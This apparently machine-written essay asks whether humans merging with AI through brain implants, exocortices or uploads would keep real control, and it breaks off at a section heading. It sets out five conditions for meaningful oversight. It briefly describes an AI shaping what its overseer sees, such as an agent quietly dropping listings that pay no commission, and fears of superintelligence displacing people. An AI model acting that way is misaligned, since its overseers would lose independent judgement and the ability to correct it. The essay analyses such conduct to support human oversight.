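# Merging humans with AI: would people keep control?

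## What do people mean by merging with AI, and what is it meant to achieve?

A merger of humans with AI is any arrangement in which a person and an AI system think or act as one unit. Several prominent technologists, including Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have argued that people will need to merge with AI in some way because it will eventually outdo them at almost everything, a level of ability usually called superintelligence. On this view, merging would let people become more capable as AI does, while those who didn't merge would have little to contribute and perhaps little say.

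In Silicon Valley the idea is called "the Merge". *The Merge*, Vance's magazine story about the first person to receive a brain implant from Musk's company Neuralink, describes it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. The proposals involve several different technologies. Some require brain surgery, others need only a chatbot, and the most radical would do away with the biological brain altogether.

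### Five types of merger

The proposals fall into five types, which differ in where the AI runs and in what passes between it and the person.

Two of the types use a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. An invasive BCI is an implant. Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, received Neuralink's implant on January 28, 2024. As Vance describes it, a surgeon removed a disc of skull, and a robot then sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, the implant sends the signals wirelessly to a computer, and decoder software turns them into cursor movements. The decoder runs on the computer, as does any chatbot Arbaugh opens with the cursor, and the implant transmits signals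 about intended movement. Vance therefore overstates the connection in writing that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". As of late 2026, such implants are mostly experimental devices for patients.

A noninvasive BCI is worn on the head and gets a poorer signal than an implanted one. The most common technique is electroencephalography (EEG), which records faint electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes BrainCo's EEG headband, which estimates how attentive a pupil is. Some Chinese schools have tried it, although other researchers doubt that such headsets measure brain activity reliably. The AI is the software that interprets the scalp signal and sends its output to the teacher, so the pupil may not benefit.

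EEG headsets are on sale, but better wearable devices, many of them based on ultrasound, are still in development. According to Constantin's *'The pieces are finally in place'* (2026), the startup Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery. Another company has published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull (Aleph, *Ultrasound imaging of the brain*, 2026). This is a promising start because blood flow follows the activity of neurons, but mapping blood vessels is still some way from reading thoughts.

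An exocortex is a set of external AI tools and agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) that do part of a person's remembering, searching, planning or acting. It needs no brain link, and this type of merger is already in daily use. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT stores details about its users and what they look up, and that the programming agent Claude Code keeps notes on its users' preferences. The AI runs on a company's servers. Users exchange words and files with it and give it permission to act.

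So is reliance on AI advisors. An AI advisor tells a person what to believe or decide but leaves the formal decision to them. Erler and Müller give the example of clinical decision support, hospital software that takes in information about a case and recommends a diagnosis, which the doctor may accept or reject. They also discuss a more ambitious proposal that nobody has built, a moral advisor that would work out what its user's stated values imply. Some versions would also monitor the user's mental state. Whether a tool is an advisor or an exocortex depends on how it is used. The same chatbot is an exocortex when it drafts a letter and an advisor when its user asks whether to send it.

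Whole-brain emulation differs from the other proposals because it would replace the brain with software. An emulation, also called an upload, is a program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. The roboticist Hans Moravec famously described how to make one in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon scans a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and writes a program that simulates each layer. The patient switches between the layer and its simulation to check that the simulation feels right, and the surgeon then removes the tissue. This continues until the skull is empty and the person is a program. An upload would not need a brain-computer interface, since it could exchange data with an AI on the same computer. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and Moravec's operation remains a thought experiment.

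### Where the idea came from

The early version of merging was a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider described it in his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis". He hoped that brains and computers would be coupled so tightly that together they would think as no human brain ever had. He had in mind better displays and faster interaction, not brain implants. Licklider conceded that machines might one day do the thinking alone, which would make the partnership a long and exciting interim, but later proponents have wanted it to last.

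Moravec's upload had a different purpose, to let people go on existing after the body fails. The inventor Ray Kurzweil combined the two aims. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and, as Fortune (2026) recounts, a point around 2045 at which humans and computers would essentially merge. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants people to inhale nanoparticles, which a magnetic cap would then use to read or stimulate neurons. This method is neither clearly invasive nor clearly noninvasive, and it is years away. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still running experiments on mice and that the cap on show was a non-working mock-up. At the launch Kurzweil complained that smartphones slow people's access to the power of AI.

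Musk had founded Neuralink on much the same complaint in 2016.

### Musk's argument

Musk explained his reasoning at length to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in 2017 in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. The summary below adds a few later remarks.

1. *AI will surpass people.* In Axios' *Elon Musk*, an interview, he compared the human future to the present of gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small corners of a world that a cleverer primate took over. The AI need not be hostile. At a Neuralink event in July 2019, which Verdict covered, Musk said that people would be left behind even if AI turned out to be benign.

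2. *People already have a link to machines, and it is slow.* Anyone with a phone is a cyborg in Musk's sense. One person with a laptop can out-calculate a skyscraper full of people with calculators, and people who leave their phones at home feel as if they had lost a limb. But everything a person wants to tell the machine has to go through what he called a "tiny straw", usually two thumbs on a screen.

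3. *A fast link would make the AI part of the person.* Musk treats the brain as two layers: the limbic system, which supplies drives and emotions, and the cortex, which reasons and plans. An AI connected at high speed would be a "digital tertiary layer" above both. Urban explains the thought by way of hunger. People say "I'm hungry", never "my limbic system is hungry", and in the same way someone whose AI layer had solved a problem would say "I got it".

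4. *Human will would therefore keep steering.* An AI tied to the wills of a great many people would bring about what a great many people want. Billions of human-AI pairs would make decisions about the future together, and governments and large corporations would have no monopoly on machine intelligence.

The alternative, Musk told Urban, was to become something like a house cat, and he added that this would be a good outcome.

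That leaves out the option of restraining the AI. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence, told Verdict that strong regulation would be more sensible than putting hardware into people's brains. Musk had considered restraint, telling Urban in 2015 that nobody should build superintelligence. Two years later he said his warnings had clearly had no impact, and he proposed merging instead. So the argument depends partly on a political judgment that nobody will stop or slow AI development, and someone who rejects that judgment has less reason to accept the rest.

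The larger difficulty is that a close link with an AI doesn't guarantee that the human steers. Musk said that the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, but it is unclear which of those two is in charge. Perhaps the limbic system is, as in one of Urban's illustrations, where the reasoning part of the brain looks on in horror while the person eats a ninth sweet. A clever AI layer would then serve people, who would often ignore it. Or perhaps the cortex is in charge, since it gets people to diet, save money and turn up on time. The AI would then manage people much as people manage their appetites. The analogy supports this second reading at least as well as the first, which Musk's conclusion depends on.

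Urban could hold on to the idea of *being* the AI for an evening, but by the next day the AI seemed like an outside voice again. Whether a feeling of unity would settle who decides is a separate question. He also asked whether a faster link could be enough when a computer would still think so much faster than a brain. Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". How far this modest claim holds depends on whether the link is what limits people's control. Erler and Müller observe that how such a radical augmentation would take place is much less clear than the ambition.

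The timetable has slipped as well. In 2017 Musk expected people without disabilities to be using the technology in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027. In 2026 the people with Neuralink implants were still patients.

### Altman's essay and Merge Labs

Altman made the same recommendation in *The Merge*, a short essay also from 2017, in which he argued that the merge had already begun and would be gradual. Like Musk, he used the phone as evidence, but he drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. Musk thought it gave people new powers, whereas Altman wrote that phones direct what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist.

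Altman nevertheless called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so humans and AI should become one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise, humans might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system) and fade away. The argument does not depend on the speed of a link, and Altman thought the merge might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He does not say who on the team would make the decisions, which is a large omission in an essay that opens with machines telling people what to do.

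Altman has kept the theme but changed the emphasis. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported. In May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wants to build tools that augment people rather than entities that replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted that post with the 2017 essay, which it read as a plan for surviving superintelligence that would give up humanity in its current form.

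Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. The company hopes to reach far more neurons than existing implants do, with less damage. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes a plan to detect neurons' activity with ultrasound, which can travel many centimetres into the brain, and to strengthen the signal with specially designed proteins attached to the neurons. The founders want a device that nearly anyone could use, perhaps one day worn outside the head, but the first version might sit under the skull on the dura, the membrane around the brain.

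Most of this technology does not yet exist in usable form. The proteins would presumably require gene therapy, and no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that the work would probably take many years. Built In's *Merge Labs* shows that the company has been advertising for machine-learning scientists and laboratory staff. There is no public sign of a device or a trial in people.

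OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives AI a central role in the design, using it to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy brain signals. AI would therefore be part of the connection as well as the system at the other end, and it would help determine what the person meant. Today's decoders already raise this problem to a lesser degree.

### Keeping up, keeping control, surviving

Musk, Altman and Kurzweil all speak as if merging would achieve one thing. They are after at least three.

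One aim is keeping up, which concerns what a person and an AI can do together. Kurzweil's complaint about slow phones reflects this aim, as does Blania's hope that a brain interface would let people understand and imagine more once very capable AI arrives. The combination can keep up even if the person doesn't improve at all. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which gets its user the right answer by doing the multiplication but doesn't make the user better at mathematics.

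Another aim is survival. For Moravec this meant that an individual mind would outlast its body, and for Altman in 2017 it meant that humanity would have a place in whatever came next.

Control differs from both because it concerns whether human judgment decides what happens. Some supporters propose merging as a means to control. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* presents the fusion of man and machine as one of the breakthroughs that people will need to maintain their collective grasp on the world. But people can also pursue control without merging. On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods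 improve and human abilities grow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, though Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check. Under such a scheme, enhancing people would be a reason to permit stronger AI.

In practice, a person can easily achieve one of the three aims without the others. An investor who lets an AI place every trade may keep up with the market but decide nothing. An upload might survive for centuries on a computer that somebody else can switch off. Arbaugh's implant let him control a cursor and a chessboard on a screen, but it was built for a purpose that has little to do with keeping up with AI.

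Musk's case for merging with AI depends on his promise that human will would stay in control. Making people faster or helping them survive would not be enough to fulfil that promise.

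## How can we tell whether the human side is in control?

Much of the careful work on human control over machines began with autonomous weapons, which, once launched, pick and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and many governments came to agree that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but engineers and lawmakers had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) and hoped it would also apply to other machines, such as self-driving cars.

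They argue that being "in the loop", meaning that the process includes a human step, is not enough for control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but he has too little information to decide anything, and he may be unable to influence the parts of the process that matter most morally.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the philosophy of free will to explain what is missing. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia or a powerful drug can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing makes it respond to somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the decision process and adapt the two requirements accordingly, calling them tracking and tracing.

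### Tracking and tracing

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances as well as what it did. If a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are near a target, the system tracks their presence if it would report them when they were there and not when they weren't. It tracks the commander's reasons if its behaviour would change when those reasons changed. A system can have a good record without tracking the relevant facts. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

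Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. The condition is not met if these two kinds of understanding are split between people. In one example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but think the weapon is more capable than it is.

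This account does not specify whose reasons the system must track, so a machine can count as under meaningful human control because it follows its designers or the legislature rather than the person using it. That is sensible for a car, which should obey traffic law whatever its passenger wants. But a brain implant that carried out its manufacturer's wishes could pass the same test even if the person with the implant had no control. For mergers, the test therefore has to be whether the particular person in the merger has control.

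The account is usefully loose in another respect, because it doesn't require a person to approve every act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who properly understands a weapon, and uses it only where it behaves as intended, could in principle keep control without approving each shot. People also control their own fingers without consciously approving each movement. Similarly, a person can control an AI by setting a policy for it, as long as the choice of policy passes the test.

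Later research on oversight, the job of supervising an automated system, is more concerned with why capable people fail at it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that an overseer needs the causal power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They include fitting intentions because they want oversight to reduce risk, but intentions don't belong in a test of control, since someone with bad intentions can still have excellent control. Self-control does belong in the test. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who has to watch a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day and may be unable to keep paying attention.

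### Five conditions for real control

Together, this work suggests five conditions, though none of these authors proposes them in this form. A person has real control over what a human-AI combination does if their choice makes a difference, they base it on understanding, they form it independently of the AI, they can stop or undo the action, and the other four conditions hold under pressure.

A choice makes a *difference* if choosing otherwise would have led to another outcome. Sterz and colleagues call a choice without this property a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a real case from 2020, when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had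 an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so the grades would have been the same even if its members had understood the problem perfectly.

In a merger, the feeling of having options would be weak evidence of having them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but there was no significant difference in felt responsibility between those with two options and those with six. A designer could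 therefore preserve the feeling of responsibility by leaving one sensible option and one hopeless one, and the researchers warn against such pseudo-choices.

*Understanding* means knowing enough about what the AI is doing, and about the consequences of accepting or refusing, to choose for relevant reasons. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 lacked it. An automatic system called MCAS sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The pilots had the power to intervene, but they hesitated and had difficulty overriding the system, which the EDPS attributes partly to poor training and to how little they could see of what it was doing.

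Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect understanding, which would be hopeless to ask for. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that engineers automate a job because the machine does it better, then ask a human to check that the machine is working properly. She thought the human could not check every step in real time, and could only judge at some higher level whether the machine's decisions were acceptable. For mergers with very capable AI, much depends on whether such a higher-level check would still catch the errors that matter.

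*Independence* means that the person has some grounds for judging the AI's proposals that the AI did not supply or shape. An independent person can still take advice, and nobody is free from all influence. Suppose a manager decides on purchases by reading summaries from the same AI that recommends them. She meets the other conditions for control, since she knows the business, her refusals take effect, and she can cancel an order the next day. But she is still not in control, because the AI chooses which facts she sees, and with a different selection she would have decided the other way.

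The EDPS also argues that a decision is equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, even when no machine has distorted the facts. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who used a program called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the program. This evidence is only suggestive, because officers who agreed with a score may have reached the same view on their own. To find out, we would need to know what they would have decided without it.

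The *power to stop or undo* concerns what happens after the choice. A commander might understand a weapon, make up her own mind and launch it at an empty building, then learn ten minutes later that children have gone inside. If she can't recall the weapon, she no longer has the control she had at launch. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in full in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), overseers of high-risk systems should be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. They should also have a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The safe state matters because a power to stop is little use if stopping does more harm than going on. If an action can't be undone, the person must be able to stop it before the point of no return.

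*Durability* means that the other conditions still hold when the person is tired, hurried, afraid of blame or competing with someone who has handed over more control. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or even forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to review the notices but worked to targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS treats Robodebt as a case of bad intentions among the reviewers, but it looks at least as much like a case of pressure, since management set the targets.

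Boredom, like pressure to meet a target, can weaken a person's oversight of a machine. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone.

Control is nominal when a human formally makes the decision but the outcome would be much the same whatever they thought. This can be worse for the human than having no role. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Many arrangements will fall between real and nominal control, because each condition can be met partly and one can fail while others hold.

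### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Nominal control is hard to detect from the outside. Suppose an AI submits the same 1,000 proposals, 20 of them bad, to two reviewers, Mara and Tom. Mara reads the proposals and rejects the 20 bad ones. Tom also rejects 20, but he picks them at random.

The approval rate is 98% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. But Tom's 20 rejections include, on average, only 20 × 20/1,000, or 0.4, bad proposals. He therefore lets through an average of 19.6 bad proposals and blocks 19.6 good ones, and about two times in three he catches no bad proposals. His accuracy still looks respectable, because he makes the right decision on about 961 of the 1,000 proposals, but someone who approved everything unread would be right on 980.

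Tom's decisions have effects, since he stops 20 proposals, but they don't track whether a proposal is good. If one of the good proposals had been bad, he would have been no more likely to reject it. His opinion of the proposals, if he has one, doesn't affect the outcome, so his control is nominal.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment. It splits the gap between the person's score and the best attainable score into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

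A simplified version of their method, applied to the example, gives one point for each right decision and treats approval as following the AI and rejection as going against it. If careful reading is enough to recognise the bad proposals, the best attainable score is 1,000. Approving everything earns 980, so human review can add at most 20 points. Tom's average is 960.8, which is 39.2 points short of the best. All of this shortfall is discrimination loss rather than reliance loss, because he follows the AI exactly as often as Mara does. It is nearly twice the 20 points that a perfect reviewer could add.

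Even Mara's record doesn't prove by itself that she is in control. If a second AI marked the bad proposals in red and she rejected whatever was red, her results would be the same, but the second AI would be making the decisions. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to interfere with the arrangement. The investigator could remove the red marks, or put them on good proposals and see whether she still rejected those. The investigator could also ask her to write down a verdict before seeing the AI's, then compare it with her final one. Finally, the investigator could order a halt partway through to see whether the system really stops, and repeat all the tests at the end of a long shift, with a quota to meet, to see whether her control holds up when she is tired and under pressure.

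Langer and colleagues contrast experiments broadly like these with a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that a stop button exists and that somebody has told the overseer that people tend to overtrust machines. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it even if its oversight doesn't work. Experiments are expensive and need expertise, and their results may not carry over to another setting or to the next version of the AI. This last problem would be serious for a merger, because if the AI in it changed every few months, a favourable result would soon stop being informative.

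### What if the AI is part of the person?

All of this assumes that the person and the AI are separate, which a supporter of merging may reject. If the AI becomes part of the person, there is no outsider left to control, and asking whether she controls it would be like asking whether she controls her own memory.

Clark and Chalmers (1998) make the philosophical case for taking this seriously in *The extended mind*. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened his notebook. In the philosopher Brie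 Gertler's reconstruction, the argument starts from the premise that the notebook's records play the same part as ordinary beliefs in causing and explaining what Otto does. If playing that part is what makes something a belief, then some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook, and his mind extends beyond his head.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it meets conditions that not every reference book would meet. Otto rarely acts on matters the notebook covers without consulting it. He can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and it is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time. Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition was necessary. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the argument altogether because they think it mistakes things that influence thinking for parts of thinking.

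Tim Urban makes a similar point in his Wait But Why essay on Neuralink. He imagines a person whose AI disagrees with her strategy at work. The dispute would be real, but it would feel to her like an internal debate, and Urban concludes that "the AI would be me."

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, apply the idea to AI safety. They argue that AI already affects what people notice and which options they consider before they consciously deliberate. Other researchers have named this "System 0", after the fast and slow kinds of thinking that psychologists call System 1 and System 2. Oversight that waits for a finished recommendation would come too late to address this influence. Gutoreva and colleagues therefore treat alignment, the agreement of an AI's aims with those of the people it acts for, as a property of the human and the AI together. They want designers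 to aim for "co-regulation", in which each side constrains the other, instead of external control.

Otto's case is hard to extend to AI because a notebook has no aims, whereas an AI agent selects and rewrites information and makes plans, and may do so in pursuit of a goal that Otto doesn't share. An AI is also most useful when it gives him answers he has never seen, and those answers can't meet the condition that he accepted them earlier. The remaining conditions are constant use, easy access and automatic acceptance. Automatic acceptance is fairly harmless when Otto is reading notes he wrote himself, but with an AI it undermines his independence. So the more fully an AI met these remaining conditions for being part of someone's mind, the less that person would check it.

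Musk's comparison with the limbic system has a related weakness. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, objects that the limbic system is not a planner that has its own goals and is smarter than the cortex. People can control their appetite for sweets by not keeping any in the house, but they could hardly expect to control a superintelligent layer in the same way.

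Feeling at one with the AI would not show that the person is in control either. Urban may be right that consulting it would feel like thinking, but in experiments on the sense of agency, psychologists can separate the feeling of having chosen from actually having chosen.

Even if we grant the whole objection, the question of control remains. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Clark and Chalmers in support of treating a machine as part of its user's decision process. They then apply to this larger process the test that Fischer and Ravizza applied to the process inside a person's head, which is whether it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic's fear is entirely inside her, yet it can override her judgment that she should go out and help someone in the street. Vincent Müller, the co-author of Erler and Müller's paper on enhancement, thinks the extended mind debate is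 merely about what counts as "mental". If he is right, the outcome of that debate does not affect the question of control.

Gutoreva and colleagues also need to distinguish real from nominal control. They want people to keep setting the goals and making the value judgments, and they warn that someone can retain "nominal control" while the AI shapes how the problem looks. Their account of System 0 strengthens the case for making independence a condition of control, because it describes how an AI could undermine a person's independence without recommending anything.

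It is less convincing as a reason to replace control with co-regulation. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that ordinary supervision breaks down once AI agents begin to change the mental strategies people use to supervise them. But people whose strategies have changed would also be poorly placed to constrain the AI under co-regulation. They suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, a statistical measure of how much can be inferred about one from the other, or by how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. Mutual information is symmetrical, so a high value doesn't show who is leading. Divergence doesn't distinguish Tom from Mara either, because both diverge from the AI equally often. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework and that how to measure its central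 concepts remains an open problem.

### Would the person still be there?

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a more radical doubt about whether the original person would still exist to control anything. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, she argues that people who replaced more and more of their brains with AI components might at some point cease to exist, even if the resulting being remembered their lives and behaved much as they had. Enthusiasts often reply that a person is a pattern of information, which can survive a change of material as a program survives a move to a new computer. Schneider finds this unconvincing because two computers could run the same pattern, and two separate beings cannot both be the original person. Radical enhancement is also meant to change the pattern, so even someone who accepts the theory has to say how much change a person can survive. Schneider considers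 the question unresolved and sees that as a reason for caution.

Survival and control are still separate questions. A patient whose memories and personality are intact has survived, but she is not in control if somebody else can reprogram her implant at will. If Schneider's worry is justified and a heavily modified successor replaces the original person, the successor might meet all five conditions in its dealings with the AI. The successor would then be in control, but the person who agreed to the modifications would not.

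## Would a faster link to the brain give people more control?

Speed could affect several of the five conditions for real control, though it isn't one of them. A person can't affect what happens if they can't give an order in time, and won't understand what an AI is doing if they can't take in the information fast enough. Musk's case for a faster link relies on speed affecting control in these ways, and it can only be right if the brain has more to send than the fingers and voice can carry.

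### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits pick out one possibility among 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. To illustrate the figure, Meister told The Transmitter that what a typist types in the next second could be any one of something like 1,000 different strings of letters.

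The typist is their main example. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second, and at five characters a word that makes ten keystrokes a second. Counting the letters on the keyboard would give nearly five bits per keystroke, but this overstates the choice because English is so predictable. After a "q", the next letter is hardly news. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, found in 1951 that a character of English carries only about one bit. The sum is therefore:

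2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply if they have to copy random letters. *The transmission sense of information* (2008) made the same calculation with 4.5 letters a word and 1.3 bits a letter, and got 11.7. Both calculations include only the differences that matter to the task, so they leave out how hard the typist hits the keys, which doesn't change the text.

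Slow fingers don't seem to be the typist's main limit. Speech is only a little faster, at 13 bits per second for a comfortable lecture, but it needs muscles too. To get closer to pure perception, Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking. The cube has 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible arrangements, or about 2<sup>65</sup>, so the competitor took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, whereas if slow hands were holding up a much faster mind, they would spend nearly all their time turning.

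The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's own table lists reading at 28 to 45, and one study of speech in 17 languages estimated 39, though its method ignores much of the redundancy in language. "Between 5 and 50" would be a fairer summary, but the comparison with the senses would barely change. A single colour-detecting cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has some six million of them, so each eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain discards nearly all of this before it affects what the person does.

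Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people could express a rich inner life if they had a faster outlet. Thoughts come one at a time, but because a person could have any one of about a thousand in the next second, it feels as though they could have them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the work, said that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get round this limit.

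### What the measurements could miss

One reply comes from Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that builds implants with high data rates and so has a commercial interest in people needing more than 10 bits per second. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* compares an implant to a roadside camera. A number plate contains only a few dozen bits of information, but the camera needs a sharp picture to read it. Similarly, an implant has to record far more data than the person is expressing, because it has to pick out the intention from the noisy activity of many neurons.

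He is right about that. Jiang (2026), who has no company to promote, likewise argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that recovering a slow stream of choices reliably may take recordings with vastly more raw bandwidth. So Zheng and Meister's figure is a poor reason to stop adding electrodes. But this point doesn't help Musk's argument much, since better recordings don't increase the amount of information in the choices themselves.

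Angle also argues that the figure leaves out most of what brains do. Describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second if 14 major joints can each take ten positions and are updated ten times a second. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* presents this as almost 50 times what Zheng and Meister measured. The comparison is unfair because it treats every joint as moving independently of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier, which overstates how much information the movement contains.

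Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), raises a better version of the objection. He considers the case "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking. That seems plausible, but the signals that keep people upright are not instructions they want to give to an AI.

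Evidence that people form plans or ideas much faster than they can express them would support Musk's argument. Jiang treats this as an open question because all existing measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Zheng and Meister similarly conceded in the first version of their paper that researchers can find out what a brain has taken in only by looking at behaviour, so they cannot directly test whether it takes in more than behaviour reveals. The cube and playing-card examples are evidence against much faster inner processing, but they don't rule it out.

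### Giving orders takes few bits

If an implant let people express themselves ten times faster, whether they gained control would depend on what was limiting their control before. A link might speed up the orders a person gives, the information that reaches them, or their understanding of that information, and speeding up one of these does not by itself speed up the others.

Orders can be very short. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one option out of 2<sup>20</sup>, or slightly more than a million, and at 10 bits per second they take two seconds. Reading the questions takes longer: if each has 15 words, a person who reads 250 words a minute needs 72 seconds for all twenty. An implant that made the answers instantaneous would cut the exchange from 74 seconds to 72.

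The short answers give the person control only if the AI presents the options fairly. Someone looking for a flat might tell an AI agent their preferences on price, district and size, and quickly narrow a million listings to one. If the agent had first removed every flat whose owner paid no commission, no answers the person gave would bring those flats back. This is the condition of independence again, and a faster output channel would not help to meet it.

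An order to stop needs only one bit, so a faster link would help by reducing delay. In a car or a fight, a few tenths of a second can be decisive. But the person first has to notice that something needs stopping. A quicker connection to the brakes would not have helped the Uber safety driver who was reportedly watching television.

Musk has a better case when the work is new. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the effort of instructing an agent as the size of the task multiplied by the share of decisions that the agent can't infer from what it knows about the person's wishes. If a project involves 10,000 decisions and the agent can guess 95% of them, the person must still supply the other 500, and a faster way to communicate them would help someone who knew what they wanted. Checking the result is a bigger job, because in the same model that work grows with everything the agent produces,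 including the parts it guessed. Checking only one in five of the project's decisions would mean checking 2,000.

### Reading what the machines produce

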